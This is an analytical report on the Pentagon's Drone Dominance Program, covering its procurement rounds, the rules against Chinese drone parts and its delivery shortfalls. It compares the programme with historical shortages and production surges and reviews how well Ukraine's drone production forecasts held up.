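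Weak demand explains much of this. According to Senator Roger Wicker's *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*, the military had rarely spent more than $100 million a year on small drones. That sum would buy 2,500 of Skydio's X10 reconnaissance drones at the price of about $40,000 each that Gonzalez and colleagues imply. Congress then appropriated $2.5 billion for small drones in a single bill.

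### Four rounds and 340,000 drones

In July 2025 defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to equip every squad with small attack drones by the end of September 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*. The military is doing this mainly through the Drone Dominance Program, a series of four competitions. In each one, drones compete in a test event called a Gauntlet, and the companies with the best scores receive orders at a price the Pentagon has announced in advance.

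The table gives the original plan, as described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* and Washington Technology's *Pentagon launches $1B program to build industrial base for U.S. attack drones* (2025).

| Round | Planned dates | Drones | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to July 2026 | 30,000 | $5,000 | $150 million |
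| 2 | August 2026 to January 2027 | 60,000 | $5,000 | $300 million |
| 3 | February to July 2027 | 100,000 | $3,000 | $300 million |
| 4 | August 2027 to January 2028 | 150,000 | $2,300 | $345 million |

The Pentagon would buy 340,000 drones for about $1.1 billion. The last round alone would require about 25,000 drones a month, six times what the largest American maker could produce in 2025. The Army has a separate, larger goal of at least a million drones within two or three years, according to DroneLife (2025), which cites Reuters.

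By February 2026 the programme's goal had shrunk. West and Metz (2026), its two leading officials, told the Senate in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* that they intended to buy "over 200,000 drones by January 2028" with the same $1.1 billion. The cost of warheads may explain the smaller goal. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets second-round prices of $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for one that fights inside buildings and trenches. It adds $3,250 for each warhead or training payload, which companies must supply for at least 60 percent of the drones. The round's 60,000 drones would therefore cost $240 million and the payloads another $117 million. If drones in the last two rounds cost $3,000 each and came with payloads in the same proportion, the remaining money would buy about 120,000 of them, for a programme total of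 210,000.

An earlier programme, Replicator, had about as much money but aimed to field far fewer systems. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023 with a goal of thousands of autonomous systems within two years. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported that the programme's future was already in doubt by January 2025, and press reports later that year put the number fielded by the deadline in the hundreds. Replicator bought larger and more expensive weapons, in quantities too small to strain the makers of motors or batteries, so its shortfall is weak evidence about limits on mass production.

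### The rules on parts

Congress has restricted Chinese drones through its annual defence acts, the National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs). The 2020 act barred the Pentagon from buying drones made in "covered countries" (mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), along with certain electronics from those countries, such as flight controllers, radios and cameras. Later acts added particular companies, and one will stop the Pentagon from buying batteries made by the Chinese company CATL from October 2027. But the acts left a large gap by not banning Chinese motors in the smallest class of drones, as LB.ua's *Tougher than the NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a Ukrainian investor, points out.

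The Drone Dominance Program closes that gap in stages, on a schedule that covers 13 groups of parts (*Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, Inside Unmanned Systems).

| Part | From August 2026 | From February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Assembled outside covered countries | Magnets and windings also made outside them; makers disclose where the rare earths came from |
| Batteries | Packs assembled outside covered countries; nothing from CATL | Cells also made outside them |

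From August 2027 an American company must also control the software code in the flight controller. Each step comes before the law requires it, because the Pentagon believes no company will build a plant for expensive non-Chinese motors until somebody promises to buy them.

Checking that drones meet the rules takes time. Inspectors who take apart drones for the Pentagon's approved list have found counterfeit parts, Chinese components and chips with the markings wiped off, in products whose paperwork looked correct. A drone can therefore leave the factory on time and still take weeks to reach soldiers.

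### What arrived in the first round

Twenty-five companies competed at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The 11 winners were to share orders for 30,000 drones (DroneXL, 2026). They had to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half months, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The table combines the figures that Breaking Defense and Roblin took from the programme's website, which lists orders and deliveries.

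| Date | Drones ordered | Drones delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in March 2026 | 30,000 | All due within 4.5 months of the orders |
| About June 2026 | 20,000 | 2,960 |
| 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | 13,440 |

Only three companies had completed their orders by late August, and most of the others had delivered about half of theirs. Officials kept quoting the planned number. In a June statement from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), Metz said "We have ordered 30,000", at about the time the website showed 20,000.

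In 2025, Ukraine's army received as many FPV drones every two days as the Pentagon received in this entire round. At $5,000 each, the Pentagon's 13,440 drones were worth $67 million, less than 3 percent of what Congress had appropriated for small drones, so money was not the binding constraint.

Even fewer drones were available to units. In late August inspectors had not yet accepted any drones from Skycutter, a British company that came first in the competition, or from two other winners, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones Corp (UDD), the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer. UDD alone had delivered 2,000. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with the parts, or that the paperwork may have been slow.

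The British Army received 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, fewer than a quarter of the American deliveries. That was too few to show whether parts makers could keep up with a large buyer.

### Parts, paperwork or inexperience

Roblin says the likely cause of the delays is a shortage of parts that meet the NDAA rules, particularly sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. West and Metz had warned in February that the orders might strain parts makers. But some of the drones were late for other reasons.

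| Position of the 30,000 planned drones on 25 August 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 13,440 |
| Ordered from companies that had started delivering, but not yet delivered | 5,900 to 7,400 |
| Ordered from Perennial Autonomy, which had delivered none | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Not ordered | 7,680 |

Perennial replaced Napatree, the third-ranked company, which still had no contract around June. The range given for Perennial's order is based on the other winners' orders, which were all between 1,500 and 3,000 drones. Perennial had meanwhile delivered other attack drones directly to American units, so the change of company probably explains the lack of recorded deliveries on this order better than a shortage does.

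The Pentagon had therefore not ordered nearly half of the 16,560 missing drones. Late deliveries from the ten companies already supplying drones made up 36 to 45 percent, which is the most that parts shortages can directly explain. Shortages could account for a larger share if companies had asked for smaller orders because they doubted they could get the parts.

Skycutter provides the best evidence that parts mattered. It entered a version of the Shrike, a drone made by its Ukrainian partner SkyFall. According to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), SkyFall produces 123,000 drones a month, and the partners redesigned this one to remove every Chinese part. SkyFall would normally make 3,000 drones in less than a day, but after five months Skycutter had not finished an order for at most 3,000. Inexperience can't explain the difference, though SkyFall may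 have given priority to its far larger Ukrainian orders.

Motors and batteries may not have been scarce in this round, because the programme banned Chinese ones only from August, after most of the drones were due. Some companies may have avoided Chinese ones anyway, so that they could enter the second round with the same design without testing it again. If so, the ban slowed production before it took effect.

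Experience clearly helped. All three companies that finished on time or nearly so had made aircraft in quantity before. Griffon Aerospace builds target drones for the military, UDD's parent company mass-produces FPV drones in Ukraine, and the Californian company Neros had been working on an Army order. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that Neros delivered its first batch for the Army early and that the Marine Corps paid $17 million for about 8,000 of its drones. That is $2,125 each, below the $2,300 that the Pentagon planned to pay in 2027. Neros bought its parts in the same market as everyone else, but its earlier orders could have let it reserve motors and cameras before its competitors needed them.

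Of the 19 companies that reached the second Gauntlet, eight were less than four years old (Terrill, 2026, *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry*). Delays caused by inexperience should shrink with each round, but a shortage of parts could get worse as orders grow.

The shortage results from the rules against Chinese parts. Chinese factories make enough motors for millions of drones a year, and the Pentagon could let its suppliers use them, much as the European Commission did for Ukraine. That would raise output only as long as China kept selling them. Manufacturing Dive reports that in August 2026 China tightened its controls on exports of drones and components to the United States, with strict case-by-case review. In a war with China, American makers would have to do without Chinese parts.

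### The second round

The second competition tested production before it tested flying in combat scenarios. Forty-nine companies brought drones to Michigan in June, and 19 advanced. Each had to deliver 120 drones two weeks before the Gauntlet or leave the competition unpaid. All 19 took part in the Gauntlet, so presumably they all met the deadline. The drones had also improved since the first round, when only 24 percent reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 long-range models flew 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

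The Pentagon announced the winners in mid-September and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. Under the published terms, the top company in each of two categories gets an order for 8,000, and each place below it gets 1,000 fewer, down to 4,000 for fifth. Neros came first in one category and third in the other, so it would receive 14,000, up from 2,400 in the first round. Perennial would receive 8,000, Skycutter 5,000 and ModalAI 4,000, so more than a quarter of the new drones would come from companies that were behind on their earlier orders in August.

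Half of each order is due two and a half months after the Pentagon places it, and the rest after five months. If the Pentagon placed the orders at the end of September, the first 30,000 drones are due in mid-December 2026 and the others by the end of February 2027. Companies lose 20 percent of the payment for drones that arrive up to three months late, and after that the Pentagon can cancel. Deliveries will therefore probably continue until about the end of May 2027.

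Under the minimum terms, only 36,000 of these 60,000 drones come with payloads, of which 27,000 are live warheads and 9,000 are for training. Soldiers would need warheads from elsewhere to use the rest in combat. Only 12,000 of the drones must be able to see at night, which limits the demand for non-Chinese thermal sensors.

Few of the drones ordered are likely to be autonomous weapons. The Pentagon expects drones that can lock on to a target, recognise one automatically or carry on after losing their radio link to score better in its tests, but it does not require any of these functions. The order figures cover all attack drones, and nobody has published what share of them are autonomous.

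### The $50 billion request

On 14 October 2026 Hegseth said the Pentagon was asking Congress for roughly $50 billion to expand its autonomous and robotic systems. He called the money a one-time investment and spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The first two rounds of Drone Dominance total about 82,000 drones.

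The $50 billion is separate from the $53.6 billion in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request, also under the name Drone Dominance. Only $16.9 billion of the 2027 request is for buying unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones, $13.5 billion to supplying forces under attack, and the rest to staff, institutions and software for cooperating drones. At the second round's average of $5,950 per drone, including payloads, $16.9 billion would buy 2.8 million small attack drones, but the money probably has to cover boats and larger aircraft as well.

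Large drone delivery totals can include few attack drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the year's deliveries to American forces in the Middle East cost about $782 million. Of the more than 25,000 items delivered, more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and about 1,300, or 5 percent, were attack drones.

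### Plants that open after the deadlines

More money cannot quickly shorten the time it takes to get a factory running. MP Materials' $1.3 billion magnet plant in Northlake, Texas, which it is developing with the Pentagon, is due to begin operating in 2028. The fourth round of Drone Dominance ends in January 2028, so the plant will make few magnets for the programme, if any.

The programme's ban on Chinese-made magnets starts in February 2027, at least eleven months before MP Materials' Northlake plant opens. Until then, motor makers will have to buy magnets from Japan, Europe or smaller American producers. The third round's 100,000 drones need only about 5 tonnes of magnets, at 50 grams per drone, but magnet makers prefer larger customers. MP Materials says companies that reserve space in Northlake may get early access to its existing plant in Fort Worth.

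Reservations at Northlake can cover magnets for up to 2 million drones a year, nearly six times the number in the whole original programme. The reservations do not commit anyone to buy. This suits small drone makers, who can't predict their needs, but it leaves MP Materials unsure how much it will sell. Its chief executive, James Litinsky, calls predicting demand "tremendously difficult".

Public money for other parts is also arriving late. In November 2026, eight months after the first-round results, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital offered Neros a conditional loan of up to $450 million to make drones and components, part of a planned $615 million investment, according to DroneLife's *Pentagon Commits Up to $450 Million to Expand U.S. Drone Manufacturing* (2026). Ukraine's Motor-G took a year and a half to develop its motors before mass production. On that schedule, a motor line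 Neros started now would be ready in mid-2028.

The Army has begun making drone motors itself. DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, reports that a depot in Tobyhanna, Pennsylvania, opened a production line on 30 June 2026. Two of its first motors went to a drone competition. The second round alone needs about 240,000 motors, assuming four per drone.

Other rules tighten in early 2027. Exemptions from a ban by the FCC, the communications regulator, on foreign-made drones and key parts expire on 1 January, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A 25 percent tariff on further drone components starts on 9 February. The government delayed it by six months to give domestic production time to grow, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), and the rate will be lower for products from some allied countries. DroneLife reports that a July order also directed the Pentagon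 to write rules requiring contractors to trace every part back to its raw materials.

The third round should begin in about March, with a larger order and a target price of around $3,000 per drone. Makers would then have to replace their magnets and battery cells, pay more for some imports and charge less, within a few months. The Pentagon could ease this by paying more or postponing a deadline. Defence companies are already asking to delay a wider ban, due in January, on Chinese magnet materials in military equipment, according to SOFX, which cites the Financial Times. A delay would probably help output in 2027 more than any plant now under construction.

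## Earlier shortages and production surges

Deliveries to the Pentagon's drone programme are late, but the programme is too young to show whether the delays will shrink with practice or grow as orders increase. Five older episodes have longer records. In three, a country lost, or seemed about to lose, much of its supply of an input that experts considered essential. In the other two, the United States tried to multiply its output of a weapon within a few years.

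### Ball bearings, 1943

Ball bearings let shafts turn with little friction, and German tanks and aircraft engines needed them in large numbers. About half of Germany's supply came from factories around the town of Schweinfurt. In the summer of 1943 British and American planners chose these factories as a "bottleneck" target whose destruction might shorten the war, according to Correll's history of the raids.

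American bombers hit the Schweinfurt bearing factories hard on 17 August. A month later, their output was 35 percent of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on captured company records. If the other half of the industry worked normally, Germany was making about two-thirds as many bearings as before. If each weapon needed a fixed number of bearings and there were no stocks, weapons output should soon have fallen by a third.

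Bombing Germany's ball bearing factories had almost no effect on its war production. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in a 1962 article on the choice of bombing targets, which a commentary on the economics site VoxEU summarises. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain ones, which have no rolling parts, would have worked. Designers switched these machines to plain bearings and saved the ball bearings for uses that needed them. The government also moved workers and equipment to rebuild the lost capacity at scattered sites. Factories had stocks to draw on, and Germany could buy more bearings from Sweden and Switzerland.

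Germany also had a lot of unused capacity. The Survey found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war, so managers could often replace a bombed machine with an idle one. Arms output tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942.

Olson criticised target planners for using models with fixed proportions, such as Leontief's. He thought it was a mistake to call any good essential, because most goods have some uses that matter and others that people can give up. Britain's food supply in the Second World War fits this view. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, but calories per person had hardly changed.

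He also cautioned that substitution works best in a rich economy, which has many inessential uses to cut, and when only part of the supply is lost. Germany met neither condition for fuel by late 1944. Allied aircraft bombed its synthetic oil plants repeatedly that summer, and in August it lost access to Romania's oilfields. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, its plans relied on capturing Allied fuel.

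The Schweinfurt bearing factories never faced such sustained pressure. The Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers in the August raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid on 14 October. They then suspended unescorted deep raids, which gave Germany months to rebuild. Schweinfurt is therefore good evidence about the effects of a sudden partial loss but weaker evidence about those of a lasting one.

### Rare earths, 2010

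In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships in disputed waters, and Japanese importers soon reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo but had already cut export quotas that summer. China produced 97 percent of the world's rare earths at the time, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014). Commentators feared lasting damage to Japanese industry and Western defence production. By mid-2011 the prices of several rare earths had risen about tenfold.

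Prices then fell back, and the feared collapse did not happen. According to the Strauss Center, a report by the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that the danger was "far lower than many fear", even though he treated China's dominance as close to a worst case. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, by Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, describes the episode as a best case for effective sanctions but finds that market adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

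Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* describes some of the adjustments to China's rare-earth export restrictions. Smugglers moved material out through neighbouring countries because Beijing could not police thousands of small miners. Oil refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts, and magnet makers found alloys that needed less rare-earth material. Over a longer period, companies abroad developed new technology. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and Schymik (2025) use evidence from 2010 and a trade model to argue that this response was strong enough for such restrictions to backfire, helping the foreign industries they were supposed to hurt.

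A drone maker could easily absorb a price shock like that of 2011, because magnets are a small part of a drone's cost. Losing the supply of magnets would be more serious. The 2010 case is not an example of that, because the quotas applied to raw materials but not finished magnets, so manufacturers could still buy magnets made in China. Japan also had its own magnet factories, which needed only the metal. China's current controls, however, cover some magnets.

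The adjustment did not last. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Buyers got through the shortage, but China went on to make nearly all of the world's strongest magnets.

### Russian gas, 2022

Germany got 55 percent of its gas from Russia in 2021, about 15 percent of all the energy it used. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists published a forecast that losing this supply would leave Germany's GDP between 0.5 and 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down" and called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

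The disagreement was about how much firms can vary the proportions of their inputs. If a country loses 30 percent of its gas and every product needs a fixed amount, output falls by 30 percent. The elasticity of substitution measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 0.1 is very low, since a 10 percent rise in the relative price of gas then cuts its relative use by only about 1 percent. But if gas makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs, even an elasticity of 0.1 reduces the loss of output from 30 percent to a little over 2 percent.

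Russia cut off most of the gas it supplied to Germany in the summer of 2022. German gas consumption fell by 20 percent, but GDP grew by 2 percent in 2022, according to Brookings' *The power of substitution*. GDP shrank by 0.5 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2023. Germany bought more gas from other countries, while its factories and households used less.

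The cut-off may have reduced growth even though the economy grew by 2 percent. In January 2022 the German government had expected growth of 3.6 percent, about 1.6 points higher. The war, high prices and interest rates caused some of the shortfall. The total shortfall is consistent with the economists' range but not with the chancellor's warning.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, also judged that the forecast had held up, though Moll and Schularick had helped make it. Hassan (2023), an outside economist, agreed in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, but added that good policy was key, because such models assume that prices still give people a reason to save gas. Germany based its gas subsidies largely on past use, so anyone who used less gas still saved the full price of it.

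Germany also benefited from a mild winter and about six months' warning, which it used to fill its gas storage. Total output held up, but energy-intensive factories cut production sharply, so the shortage was real for industries such as chemicals.

### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for enough factories to build 50,000 aircraft a year. The United States built fewer than 13,000 that year, about half of them civilian. In January 1942 he raised the goals to 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943.

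| Year | Aircraft made | Multiple of the previous year | Share of Roosevelt's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,856 | | |
| 1940 | 12,804 | 2.2 | |
| 1941 | 26,277 | 2.1 | |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | |

By the end of 1942, US factories were building aircraft at a rate of more than 50,000 a year, about two and a half years after Roosevelt first asked for that rate. Later goals were too high, but output still grew sixteenfold in five years. Many of the aircraft were also getting much larger, so the work required grew faster than the number built.

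Ukrainian drone output has so far followed a curve similar to that of American aircraft output, growing more slowly each year. American growth slowed at the end largely because the armed forces no longer needed more aircraft. People who expect Ukrainian output to reach a limit cite shortages of money and skilled workers.

Established aircraft makers built most of the 300,000 or so military aircraft that the United States produced during the Second World War. The industry's floor space grew more than tenfold between 1940 and the end of 1943. Contrary to the popular account, converted car factories built only a small share of the aircraft. General Motors converted five car plants, which built about 13,000 aircraft for the navy, roughly 4 percent of the national total. Car companies as a group assembled about 27,000 aircraft and made roughly half of the engines, but they did some of this work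 in new plants that the government paid for.

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, was slow to start. Ford began building it in the spring of 1941, the first complete bomber came out in the autumn of 1942, and the plant reached its planned rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944.

Car companies contributed managers, trained workers, suppliers and machine tools. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2016) compared the machines installed in American and German metalworking and found similar types in different ratios. Such machines can make parts for many products, which helps explain how companies switched from one product to another.

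Manufacturers also had secure orders. France and Britain bought American aircraft before the United States entered the war, which paid for the first expansion. The US government later financed most of the new plants. It also stopped civilian car production in February 1942, which gave car companies a strong reason to take military work.

### American artillery shells since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army was making about 14,000 shells a month for its 155 mm howitzers, roughly what American units fired in training. Officials aimed for 85,000 a month by 2028, as Defense Daily reported, then 70,000 or 80,000 by 2025, and finally 100,000 by 2025, an increase covered in Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) compares progress up to June 2025 with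 the schedule the Army published in February 2024.

| Target date | Planned shells a month | Nearest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 60,000 | 40,000 (late 2024) |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | 40,000 (June 2025) |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | 36,000 (March 2026) |

The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) gives the latest figure, which is lower than the Army's own figure from the year before. Output may have fallen, or the inspectors may have counted differently. After four years, the Army was making about two and a half times as many shells as at the start and had reached 36 percent of its goal.

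Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) traces the shortfall to four plants that make the shells' steel bodies. Money was not the problem, since the Army had already put nearly $5 billion into the expansion by June 2025.

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
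| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

Inspectors named metal parts as the factor limiting US production of 155 mm shells, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). But the plants made about 46,000 shell bodies, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. The extra bodies could be work in progress, or a later step may also have limited output.

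Metal parts were also the first limit in 2022. Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition production, told Janes that explosives and propellants had become the limit by the time the plant in Mesquite, Texas, opened. In October 2025 he said the limit was propelling charges, the bags of powder that fire the shell. The United States could not make the grade of nitrocellulose they need and had to import it, so the Army brought back an older charge that uses another grade, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025). The Army also had to find new sources of TNT, which the United States stopped making in 1986 and had been buying from Ukraine and Russia. Metal parts became the main limit again when the Mesquite plant failed.

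General Dynamics, which runs the Mesquite plant, chose Turkish machinery designed for an older shell because it was available immediately. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former company and government employees, found that the Army ordered three production lines without competitive bidding and without proof that the machines could make the newer shell. The company missed eight deadlines, and the factory cost taxpayers $533 million. A conventional line might have delivered shells sooner, even with a later planned start.

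The Army now expects 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If the three other plants reach their combined goal of 71,000, the total will be 100,000, more than three years late. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, also reports that the Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. The Army can make full use of that capacity only if the plants produce enough bodies.

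Production problems have affected more than one type of shell. A watchdog found that the contractor for a new 120 mm tank round had delivered 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*).

### Why some adjustments were fast

The three countries that lost an input got through the worst of the shortage within months or a few years, whereas both American surges missed their official goals. This is partly because a country short of an input can immediately cut less important uses, while a country that wants many more weapons has to build production capacity.

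| Case | Stocks | Substitutes | Factories ready to use | Demand or orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | Yes | Plain bearings | Idle machines and space | Wartime priority |
| Rare earths | Some | Other catalysts, leaner alloys | Japanese magnet plants | Commercial, high prices |
| Gas | Filled during 2022 | Gas from other countries, lower use | Existing pipelines | Commercial, high prices |
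| Aircraft | Few | Little help | Aircraft and car plants, many new ones | Government orders and finance |
| Shells | Millions | An older charge | Few, most from the Second World War | Large government funding |

Stockpiles gave people time to find a substitute, and also hid how slowly shell production was growing. The United States gave Ukraine more than 3 million 155 mm shells, which would take about seven years to make at the March 2026 production rate. A stockpile of finished drones is less of a buffer than a stockpile of shells because drones go out of date much sooner.

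Substitutes mattered most when workers could use them without a new factory. Plain bearings and gas shipped from elsewhere were available almost immediately. Ukraine switched quickly to fibre-optic drones because builders only had to add a cable to a drone they already made.

Existing factories explain much of the contrast between aircraft and shells. The United States had a huge metalworking industry in 1940, but by 2022 a single company made all of the country's 155 mm shell bodies, mostly in a century-old plant. Key machines came from foreign makers with long waiting lists. Drone assembly is easier to expand, because workers can put together bought parts in almost any building. Making magnets or thermal sensors is more like making shells, since it requires specialised equipment, has long lead times and involves tests that a new factory may fail. An army can therefore raise drone output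 quickly while it can buy parts, but only slowly once it has to make them itself.

China is best placed to copy the American industrial conversion of the 1940s, because it could switch its huge civilian drone industry to military work. American consumer drone production is tiny by comparison.

Secure orders seem necessary but not sufficient for increasing production. Defense Daily's *Wormuth Says Multi-Year Deals ‘Helpful’ To Boosting Munitions Production* reports that company leaders told Army Secretary Christine Wormuth they needed a "constant demand signal" before they expanded. Ukrainian drone makers also complain about short contracts. But the shell plants fell behind despite having billions of dollars. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether there is money for machines and whether anyone has already made the product on them.

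### How far the cases apply

Five cases are too few for a base rate, and they are a biased sample. Writers remember Schweinfurt and the German gas debate because confident predictions of disaster were wrong, while shortages that did the expected damage attract less attention. In 2021 a shortage of chips, often worth a few dollars each, cut car production by around ten million vehicles by common estimates, and carmakers needed about two years to recover. That case is a closer analogy for a drone factory waiting for motors than a national economy saving gas is. Japan in 1945 is another example of a damaging shortage, since it ran desperately short of oil and aluminium ore after Allied attacks sank most of its merchant fleet.

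The losses in the reassuring cases were also smaller than those a full Chinese cut-off would cause. Germany temporarily lost about a third of its bearing output and had to replace 55 percent of its gas. China makes 94 percent of the world's sintered magnets and more than 80 percent of its lithium-ion cells. Its share of rare-earth mining has fallen since 2010, but its control of the later steps, where a new supplier needs the most time and skill, has grown.

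Olson's point about uses favours drone makers. Even factories outside China make many times more magnets than drones need, so governments could supply drone makers by diverting magnets from less urgent products. In 1943 the German state could order its own factories to do that. Ukraine has no magnet industry to command, so it would have to outbid foreign companies or persuade their governments to give it priority. It could afford to bid high, but that would help only if the sellers were free to accept.

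National totals can also hide a serious loss. German GDP held up while chemical plants cut production. Similarly, an army could keep the same number of drones but lose most of those that can see at night, and someone who counted only airframes would conclude that it had adapted.

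## How past forecasts have done

Roosevelt's aircraft goals and the US Army's shell schedule were forecasts of a kind, and output fell short of both. President Volodymyr Zelensky told a press conference on 19 December 2023 that Ukraine would make one million FPV drones in 2024 (President of Ukraine, 2023). This was the country's first national drone goal, and output exceeded it.

### Ukraine's targets

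The day after Zelensky promised a million drones, Oleksandr Kamyshin, then minister for strategic industries, explained that the figure covered only FPV drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine to produce not only a million FPV drones* (2023) reports that he also set goals of more than 10,000 medium-range attack drones and more than 1,000 with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres. Factories were making just over 50,000 FPV drones a month that December. Militarnyi's *Kamyshin* (2023) notes that this rate would produce only 600,000 in 2024.

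About 1.2 million FPV drones reached the army in 2024, and Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian-made drones constituted 96.2% of all UAVs supplied to the Defence Forces* (2024) says that companies made more than 1.5 million. Deliveries therefore exceeded Kamyshin's goal of one million by about 20 percent, and production exceeded it by more than 50 percent. Ukrainian News' *Ukraine manages to exceed plans for production of drones* (2024) reports that a deputy defence minister said Ukraine had also exceeded Kamyshin's other two goals, but he refused to give figures.

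The goal was less ambitious than it sounded, because Ukraine had already made about 800,000 drones of all types in 2023. In September 2024 the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, said the ministry had also told the market it would buy more than a million drones (Euromaidan Press, 2024). Companies could expand during the year to fill those orders, which a forecast based on December's pace could not account for.

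The ministry's next target was much higher, at 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. This was as many as it thought the industry could make, according to *The Ministry of Defence plans to procure 4.5 million FPV drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2025). The army received 3 million, a third fewer than planned. The ministry's drone budget of 110 billion hryvnias, about $2.6 billion, would have covered 4.5 million drones at $580 each, though some of it had to pay for other types.

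A target equal to capacity could be met only if every company produced at its maximum rate all year. Ukrainska Pravda's *Engineers, missile strikes and high technology* (2026) explains that companies report capacity by estimating how many facilities they could build, machines they could buy and people they could hire. It calls labour the main bottleneck and reports that FPV makers have opened their own schools to teach recruits to solder. Contracts also end in December, and companies can be idle for several months before the next ones start. A two-month gap alone would cut annual output from 4.5 million drones to 3.75 million.

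Late deliveries seem to explain less of the gap. By 26 December 2025 the procurement agency had fulfilled 91 percent of its contracts for the year's military needs, up from about half in 2024, although these figures cover all weapons. *War of drones and war of budgets* (2025), an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net, reports that orders in 2025 were below production capacity.

The table compares each forecast with the outcome for the same kind of drone, where one exists.

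| Forecast | What it counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million in 2024 (December 2023) | FPV drones made | 1.2 million delivered, over 1.5 million made |
| 4.5 million in 2025 (2025) | FPV drones bought | 3 million delivered |
| 4 million in 2025 (June 2025) | Drones supplied to the front, type not stated | 3 million FPV drones, plus other types |
| Over 4.5 million in 2025 (October 2025) | All types made | More than 4 million |
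| Over 2 million in 2025 (October 2025) | FPV drones made | 3 million delivered |
| Over 7 million in 2026 (January 2026) | All types made | Not yet known |
| About 10 million in 2026 (June 2026) | All types made | Not yet known |

Umerov made the June 2025 forecast. The army had received up to 1.5 million drones by then, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says* (2025). Doubling that figure gives 3 million, which matches the year's FPV deliveries, though Umerov may have been counting other types too. OSW made the October forecasts, and its FPV figure was a third too low with less than three months of the year left.

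### The 2026 figures

In January, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Sergiy Boyev, announced the plan for more than 7 million drones (RBC-Ukraine, *Millions of drones a year*, 2026). The figure of 10 million first referred to capacity. In June 2026 Zelensky expected the country to make about 10 million by the end of the year (Костенко, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). By July he was treating that figure as current output and had set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

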